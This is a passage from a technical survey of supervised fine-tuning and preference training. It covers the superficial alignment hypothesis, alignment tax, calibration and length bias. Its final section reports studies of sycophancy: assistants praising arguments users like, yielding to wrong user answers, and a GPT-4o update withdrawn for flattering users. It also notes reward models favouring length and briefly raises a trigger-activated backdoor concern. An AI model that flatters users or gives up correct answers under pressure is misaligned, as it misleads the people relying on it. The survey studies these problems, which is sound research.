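$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

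The left side is the SFT update. The right side looks like a policy gradient on the model's own samples, where the reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, divided by the model's probability of doing so. The equation holds whenever that probability is above zero. Wu and colleagues see the division as the flaw in SFT because it gives a huge weight to demonstrations the model finds unlikely, which encourages overfitting.

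The identity supports only a comparative version of that claim. A response with a tiny probability has a huge weight but is almost never sampled, so the two effects cancel. SFT still pushes harder on unlikely demonstrations than reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward would. For response C, with a probability of 0.2, the push is five times as large. If the demonstration were a real answer of several hundred tokens, a model trained with the exact-match reward would practically never earn it, and so would learn nothing.

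The "reward" in the identity also contains the policy's own probability, so it changes at every step of training, whereas a reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. The gradients agree at each step, but there is no fixed reward whose expected value SFT maximises along the same path. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion from the identity, that training with both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective", is therefore too strong.

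To remove the division, Wu and colleagues multiply the loss by the model's probability, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). Multiplying by the probability of a whole response would cause numerical problems, so they apply the multiplier to each token separately. This step from a sequence-level derivation to a token-level method has practical support but no proof. A probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability, so DFT maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms. The sum of probabilities, unlike the sum of logarithms, does not correspond to the likelihood of the response. With DFT, the model also learns least from the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability.

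Wu and colleagues tested the change on mathematics by training five models on 100,000 worked solutions. Over five benchmarks, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. The gains were much smaller for the Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, which rose from 1.2 to 3.2 with SFT and to 4.7 with DFT. The tests sampled answers at random from the models' full distributions, which favours a method that concentrates probability on likely tokens, so some of the gain may come from that concentration rather than from better reasoning. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* starts from the same analogy but changes a different part of the update. It replaces SFT's baseline of zero with the model's current chance of success on each question, so that questions the model has already mastered count for less.

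## Whether supervised fine-tuning draws out existing abilities or adds new ones

The SFT loss raises the probability of a demonstrated answer whether or not the model could already have written something like it, so the loss alone does not determine whether fine-tuning adds an ability or draws out an existing one. Researchers have mostly looked for the least training, or the smallest change to a model, needed to match a fully tuned one. If very little is enough, the model probably had the ability already.

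### A thousand examples

The best-known attempt to test whether supervised fine-tuning mainly draws out existing abilities is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that training after pretraining mainly selects the format of a model's responses. If that is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough to tune a model, so *LIMA* used exactly 1,000.

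Of the 1,000 examples, the team took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters, using the ordinary SFT loss and no comparisons between answers. As with InstructGPT, error on held-out text rose while the answers got better, so the team chose the final version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth passes over the data.

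Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts and judged LIMA's equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model that Zhou and colleagues trained from the same base on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples. The Alpaca comparison is the most informative because only the fine-tuning data differed. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so the comparison with it can't show that 1,000 demonstrations do more than RLHF.

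Two smaller experiments supported the same reading. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers, and a sixteenfold increase did not raise the helpfulness scores ChatGPT gave the models' replies. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the scores by half a point on a six-point scale. When the researchers added 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training set, which had contained none, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse, so the ability must have come mostly from pretraining.

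The main weakness was the evaluation. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, objects that the published results were unusually bare, with no benchmark tests. People may prefer a model's answers to open-ended prompts even if it knows less or reasons worse than another model. The test prompts were also close to the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they disclose that the writers of the test prompts had been in significant contact with the writers of the training prompts. On 20 test prompts unlike any in the training set, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. These figures are close to the overall results, but the sample is small.

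The post also points out that nobody defined how well a model must behave to count as "sufficiently" tuned. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, which might or might not qualify. The post also argues on theoretical grounds that SFT can't rule out a writer who behaves well until some trigger, because a small set of good examples is consistent with such a writer too. But this argument is about which behaviour a model adopts, and it could be right even if every ability came from pretraining. Even if alignment is mostly format, it is an assumption that a few examples are enough, since a model might need many to select the right format reliably.

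Research on imitating proprietary models gave another reason to distrust preference ratings. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that open models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style more than its abilities. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, take this as a sign that factual answers depend on a strong base model. The finding supports the idea that SFT adds little ability. It also means that a model can sound like a better one without matching its abilities, a possibility that LIMA's evaluation could not rule out.

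### Matching a tuned model with a prompt

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, but results were similar for two pairs in which the tuned model had gone through only SFT.

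The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", which organise an answer, refuse a request or open a list. Tokens that carried facts mostly stayed the same. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write a good answer by itself.

These percentages make tuning look smaller than it is, for two reasons. The base model was always given the beginning of an answer written by the tuned model, which it might never have written on its own. Counting tokens also gives a comma the same weight as the last digit of a sum. In a 200-token answer, the two models' first choices would differ at about 45 positions, and one of those could decide whether the answer is right.

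In the second part of the work, the base model writes the whole answer, which avoids the first problem. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, with general instructions and three example answers, and called the method URIAL. GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy. ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to 200 harmful or provocative questions.

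| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (SFT), 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the base model already had any ability it shows with URIAL. For everyday questions, this is stronger evidence than LIMA's. The scores still depend partly on style. Lin and colleagues modelled the example answers on those of ChatGPT and similar assistants, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list and a closing summary, and then used OpenAI's models as graders. People agreed with the GPT-based judgements in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, which supports the scores, but people may like the same style. On coding and mathematics, the open models remained weak with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues say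 that such tasks may still need training.

### Tasks with right answers

On tasks of that kind, performance doesn't level off after a thousand examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that take two steps to answer. The sets ran from 100 examples to between 2,700 and 15,000, depending on the task. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

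$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ differs by model and task. If it were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy kept rising with more demonstrations over the range tested, though each curve was fitted to only a few points and can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The mathematics curve had a similar shape on GSM1k, a newer set of problems that the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

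The same work shows how badly preference judgements can mislead. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses, using the same instructions as Zhou and colleagues, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%. On the two-step questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model.

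Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake to see what the extra examples taught. Formatting mistakes had almost stopped falling after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. This is good evidence that the later gains weren't about format, but weaker evidence that the models gained new abilities. The researchers allow that the models may have improved their reasoning or learned to "apply it effectively", and a power law would look the same in either case. A base model that reasons correctly only occasionally might need thousands of examples before it does so reliably.

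### New facts

Facts give a cleaner test than skills because researchers can choose facts that are newer than the pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cut-off for Llama 3 8B's training data. For each event they wrote a direct question about the new fact, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a second question that required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They supplied the events either by fine-tuning on the direct questions or by putting the event in the prompt. They tried both methods with the base model and with a version first fine-tuned on two-step questions about older facts.

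| Model | New facts supplied by | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 8% | 12% |
| Base | Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% |
| Base | Prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Tuned on two-step questions | Nothing | 32% | 27% |
| Tuned on two-step questions | Fine-tuning | 81% | 55% |
| Tuned on two-step questions | Prompt | 86% | 71% |

Scores on direct questions after fine-tuning mostly measure memory, because the models had trained on those questions. The two-step questions weren't in the training data, yet accuracy on them rose by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the tuned one, so SFT can add facts that a model later uses.

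The rows where the prompt supplied the event are evidence about ability, because the model had the event both times and earlier training on two-step questions still raised accuracy from 34% to 71%. Part of that gain probably came from learning the format, since the base model scored 48% when trained on LIMA's examples instead. The other 23 points came from practice with this type of question. Each score is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these differences are larger.

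Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as they learn them, become more prone to hallucination (stating false things as if they were true). Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar problem in models that recalled the relevant event before answering. Even after the models were trained on the events, invented details were a major source of mistakes. Earlier training on two-step questions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The form of the training text also mattered. The base model answered only 16% of the two-step questions correctly after training on the events as plain text, compared with 37% after training on questions and answers.

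### Where the change sits in the network

If SFT only changes format, a small adjustment near the model's output might be enough to reproduce its effects. A language model uses many layers to turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. A final layer, a matrix $W$, converts $h$ into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) call knowledge superficial if a change to this final layer can capture it. They froze everything else in a Llama 2 base model and trained a correction $\Delta W$ so that the scores $(W + \Delta W)h$ gave next-token probabilities close to those of the chat version.

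Like the chat models, the corrected base models gave no toxic or unsafe responses in the tests. Across the two model sizes tested, the correction recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 3.7% of the problems, the corrected one 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the correction recovered 78% of the gain. Llama 2's chat versions had gone through RLHF as well as SFT, so these figures reflect the combined effect of both.

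One of the paper's examples asks for the total cost of an order of pastries. The corrected model set out the steps properly and found the three costs, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The base model's most likely first digit for the total was 8, while the chat model's was 6. By the measure that Lin and colleagues used, this is one changed token among dozens, although it determines whether the answer is correct.

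Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied SFT without RLHF in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, comparing base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and the OLMo 2 models (1 billion to 32 billion parameters). In the largest model, they measured how similarly the two versions arrange a set of texts internally, on a scale where 1 means identically. The similarity stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. Weights also changed most in the final layers.

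The layers that change most were not the best ones to train, so the location of the changes is not enough to show that SFT works near the surface. Zhao and colleagues divided each model's layers into five blocks and fine-tuned small sets of added weights, called adapters, in selected blocks only. For OLMo 2 7B, training one of the middle blocks gave 37.5% on GSM8K, against 28% when the adapters covered all layers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. Together with Chen's results, this indicates that SFT's effect on mathematics involves more than the choice of words at the output.

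Zhao and colleagues also propose that new information is stored in the middle layers, where it merges with the model's existing knowledge. Their evidence is weak. Swapping blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 13B changed scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.001 to 0.003. A middle layer could also be the best place to draw out an existing ability as well as to store a new one.

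### Measuring adaptation in bits

These studies each use a different criterion for calling a change superficial: few examples, few altered tokens, no new weights, or an adjustment to one layer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single measure for all of them, the amount of information someone has to add to a model before it performs a task well.

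A task consists of a range of inputs, such as word problems, and a rule for scoring outputs, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task $T$ is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}$$

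A program that solves word problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to contain a command of English and arithmetic. Now suppose the program may also use a pretrained model, whose weights $\theta$ don't count towards its length. The shortest program is then $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ bits long. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model holds about the task:

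$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how small because they see no principled cutoff. Instead, they plot the best score found at each length.

No procedure can compute the shortest length, but any working program gives an upper bound on it. The team built programs in three ways:

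1. Some put worked examples or instructions into the model's prompt, as URIAL does.
2. Others contained a set of training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering.
3. The longest contained the weights of an adapter that the researchers had trained beforehand.

They compressed the text in these programs with the model itself. This method needs about $-\log_2 \pi$ bits for a text to which the model gives probability $\pi$, which is the SFT loss measured in bits. The three-token demonstration from the discussion of that loss, which had a probability of 0.09, would take about 3.5 bits. Text therefore adds almost nothing to a program's length if the model already gives it a probability near 1, and adds more as that probability falls.

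The tests used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. For the main experiments, the team used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's developers added instructions and worked reasoning to the training data. In current models, an ability "already in the base model" may come from such additions, and using the earlier checkpoints removes much of that doubt.

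With a minimal prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In any method that could produce so short a program, the Python script takes up at least 2,832 of those bits, which leaves at most 1,526 bits (191 bytes) for the examples. That is too little to teach arithmetic and reading comprehension, so the ability to solve most of these problems must have been in the pretrained weights. This is the strongest evidence for elicitation so far. Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

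Further gains took much longer programs. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image file, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K to 78.4%. That gain of 6 percentage points required a program about 275 times as long, and the longest programs did not do substantially better.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this pattern to answer the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert had taken the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible performance. The new definition includes a target score, so a short program may be enough to do a task well even if doing it as well as possible takes a longer one, and both sides' data can be right. In response to Chen and colleagues, they argue that a change can be superficial without being in the last layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo 3 7B for GSM8K, the resulting program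 was neither short nor accurate. They also correct an argument on their own side, that a fine-tuning update contains little information because it can be compressed to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest training set they used.

The first of these replies makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because without a threshold for length or score, almost any result is a point on some curve. The team also can't estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the length without a model, so the claim that the tasks are complex rests on plausibility. And they count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The adapters, for example, came from training on full datasets. A short program shows that little information is missing, but not that a developer could find it with little data.

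The team then measured how post-training changes these lengths. To reach its best score, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and about 25 million on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as avoiding commas. After post-training, adding more than 10,000 bits made little difference. They interpret this as a precise sense in which post-training draws out existing abilities, because strong performance that once took megabytes of extra information now takes about a kilobyte or less.

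The shorter programs could equally mean that post-training added new information to the model's weights. The measure counts the length of the program but not the information in the weights, so a program would no longer need to supply anything that post-training had stored there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the developers included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in the post-training of both models, and the researchers ran two further tasks to try to separate the effects. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program they tried got the pretrained model that far. The experiment gives only upper bounds on program length, so a short program that does so may still exist, but this part of the gain is where new ability is most likely. Olmo 3's post-training included reinforcement learning as well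 as SFT, so the experiment can't assign the gain to either.

Some of the bounds are probably very loose. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of all its weights. But those weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset of about 30 million bits, by the team's count, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly would be more than a thousand times shorter.

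### Light and heavy post-training

Lambert supports elicitation for more practical reasons. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis, which a team keeps for a season while making the car much faster by improving the parts around it. His example is OLMoE, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pretraining. This shows how much post-training can improve results from one base model, though the score would also have risen if the second version had learned new skills.

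His earlier essay on the blog Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, makes a stronger claim. He grants that Raghavendra and colleagues showed that post-training can teach new skills, but argues that drawing out existing behaviour is far more efficient and that this wouldn't change soon. Because it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, he thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining. That assumption is sensible for a developer, but it is a poor rule for weighing evidence because pretraining text contains at least traces of most skills. His best argument is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can raise mathematics scores more than training on millions of worked solutions, which suggests that the model needed practice more than instruction. Whether reinforcement learning itself adds abilities is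 a separate dispute.

In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert limits the theory to light post-training, which specialises an existing model. Besides DeepSeek R1's 5%, he cites research on scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a single experimental run can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Compute is only indirect evidence of new abilities, however, because a long search for something the model could already do would also use a lot of it. Still, the more a model trains after pretraining, the less safe it is to assume that all its abilities came from pretraining.

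Lambert draws the line between light and heavy training, regardless of the method. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, similarly argue that the common view that models imitate through SFT and discover through reinforcement learning is too coarse. SFT can also be heavy. Olmo 3 used 2.25 million demonstrations, compared with LIMA's 1,000.

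### Which versions of the claim hold

Fine-tuning on 100 news events taught a model new facts, which refutes the claim Raghavendra and colleagues tested, that a model learns its knowledge *entirely* during pretraining. It doesn't count against the weaker claim by Zhou and colleagues, that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" during pretraining, because the model learned only a hundred facts, slowly and with errors.

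A small set of demonstrations is enough to make a model respond in the style of a chat assistant, and a prompt with three examples can achieve much of the same effect. For mathematics, coding and multi-step questions, the model needs more demonstrations to get close to the best score that fine-tuning can reach.

The claim that supervised fine-tuning changes only style holds best for refusals and toxic language in Llama 2, where adjusting the last layer reproduced the whole effect of fine-tuning. The claim fails for arithmetic, where the same adjustment left more than 40% of the gain unexplained.

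The evidence best supports a narrower version of the original hypothesis, in which a pretrained model already has most of the ability that light fine-tuning reveals on familiar tasks such as grade-school word problems. This evidence comes from models with up to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that are easy by the standards of late 2026. None of these experiments isolates the effect of SFT on millions of long reasoning examples on a base model, so it is still unclear whether the most extensive fine-tuning in current use draws out existing abilities or adds new ones.

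## What training on human preferences changes in a model

Preference training usually starts from a model that SFT has already taught to write acceptable answers. Its early developers evaluated it by asking people to compare the model's answers from before and after the training, and people preferred the new answers by wide margins. Later researchers found that better content explained only part of this gain.

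### Two comparisons with SFT

OpenAI tried the method on summaries before applying it to general instructions. In an earlier attempt, contractors had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained their contractors closely and checked their judgements throughout. They used 123,169 Reddit posts to which users had added their own summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The SFT models learned to imitate those summaries. For RLHF, contractors compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the remaining steps were much like InstructGPT's.

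The contractors then compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' writers had supplied. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, and contractors gave 45% of its summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the writers' own.

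The SFT models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while RLHF also used thousands of hours of paid human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their result shows that RLHF improved on SFT trained on free data, but it leaves open whether SFT would have done as well if the same money had been spent on demonstrations.

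Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of the same-size SFT model 73.4% of the time, and to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. The comparison with SFT doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in.

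TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. With a standard prompt, GPT-3 gave true answers to 28% of the questions, the SFT model to 52% and InstructGPT, the RLHF model, to 71%. The shares of answers that were both true and informative were 25%, 27% and 69% respectively. The SFT model's gain over GPT-3 in true answers therefore came mostly from uninformative ones, while nearly all of InstructGPT's true answers were informative.

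RLHF on contractors' preferences made InstructGPT follow instructions about tone more closely than GPT-3 did, including instructions to be offensive. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT had a lower automatic toxicity score than GPT-3 (0.196 against 0.233). When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it had a higher score (0.400 against 0.285). With no instruction about tone, the two models scored almost the same (0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3).

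### Benchmarks, exams and confidence

Contractors preferred the RLHF models, but these models did worse on several public benchmarks. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
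| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues call these losses an "alignment tax." Part of the loss on DROP and SQuAD may come from the style of the answers, because both benchmarks measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but chatty answer scores badly. Style can't explain the loss on HellaSwag, where the model only has to give the right ending the highest probability.

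The pretraining updates, which used eight pretraining examples for each response the policy wrote, restored most of the scores without changing the contractors' preferences much. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it lowered the reward considerably.

SFT caused some of the decline in benchmark performance. On DROP, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model scored 15.8, and the model trained with the full RLHF recipe, including pretraining updates, scored 15.2.

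A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared a much stronger model before and after post-training. On the multiple-choice sections of a set of academic and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. This is good evidence that RLHF shapes preferences and adds no ability, though the prompts included worked examples, which help a base model more than a chat model. The report's TruthfulQA results count against that view, because the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the large improvement came after RLHF. However, OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained any TruthfulQA questions.

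Post-training also made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when it gives an answer a 60% probability. The base model came close to this on a sample of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the post-trained model did not.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how training can make a model overconfident without changing its exam scores. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, and the reward equals each option's chance of being right. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives A a probability of 92%. A is still the model's first choice and still right 60% of the time, but the model is now far too confident. OpenAI didn't publish enough detail to show whether this happened to GPT-4, or how much SFT contributed.

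Preference training can also raise benchmark scores, as DPO did in the Olmo 3 experiment. Scores can rise because a model uses an existing ability more reliably, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has gained a new one.

### Longer answers

Models tend to write more after RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF the added length explains, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of comparisons. People made the comparisons in WebGPT, which covers long answers to general questions. The second set used votes on Stack Exchange answers, and a language model generated the comparisons in the third, RLCD.

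Researchers sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. If PPO had improved the answers in ways other than length, rewards should have risen within the groups too.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
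| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. The win rates hardly changed. OpenAI models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour longer responses, so the win-rate rows are weaker evidence than the reward row.

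The problem came from the reward model. On the WebGPT data, its choices matched people's preferences 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated strongly with response length (0.72). When the researchers balanced the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the model had learned little besides length from these 19,600 comparisons. A form of data augmentation worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

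Length explains less of the earlier result on summaries, where people judged the outputs and the task limited their length. Stiennon and colleagues found that length accounted for about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. After they corrected for it, contractors still preferred the RLHF model's summaries at that size to the ones people had written of their own posts about 65% of the time. But the reward model was still biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a second group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

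There is strong evidence that reward models of that period overrated length, but weaker evidence that the extra words were worthless to readers. In an appendix to his textbook, Lambert answers the charge that RLHF is "only style" by arguing that style carries information and so has value. The summaries support him to some extent, because the RLHF models' clearest advantage was in coverage, the amount of important information they kept. Singhal's results also lend him some support. Sampling eight SFT answers and keeping the longest gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT, while PPO with the length-only reward reached 56% with shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to gain length.

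### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned an answer, the early model Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

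"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether people prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 human comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a model was then fitted to predict people's choices from those features. Any one feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but being more truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred.

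A bias of that size sounds harmless, but optimisation can magnify it. Call $A$ the set of responses that agree with the user. Adding up the formula for the RLHF optimum over the responses in $A$ and over the rest gives the new odds of agreement:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(\text{not } A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{not } A\big]}$$

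Agreement becomes more common whenever the last fraction is above 1. If people choose the agreeing response 56% of the time, all else being equal, its reward under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.24 higher than the other response's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 11, so a model that agreed 40% of the time would agree 88% of the time. This is an upper estimate rather than a forecast, because real training stops well short of the optimum and rewards other things too.

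*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference training can make a model agree with users more, and proposes a correction. The correction selects the policy closest, by KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce, choosing only from policies that agree with users no more than the model did before this training. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of comparison data can solve the problem, because a choice between two responses can't show whether the chosen one was better or only more agreeable.

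That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic just by putting a request for truthful answers before each dialogue it scored. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. On the hardest of 266 common misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a helpful correction 45% of the time. People also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder.

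Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so RLHF can't have been the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in 13 open checkpoints from five model families, from base models through SFT and preference training to release. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained checkpoint. Since SFT is the first stage after the base model, this tendency can start before any training on comparisons. When the user's objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

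The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

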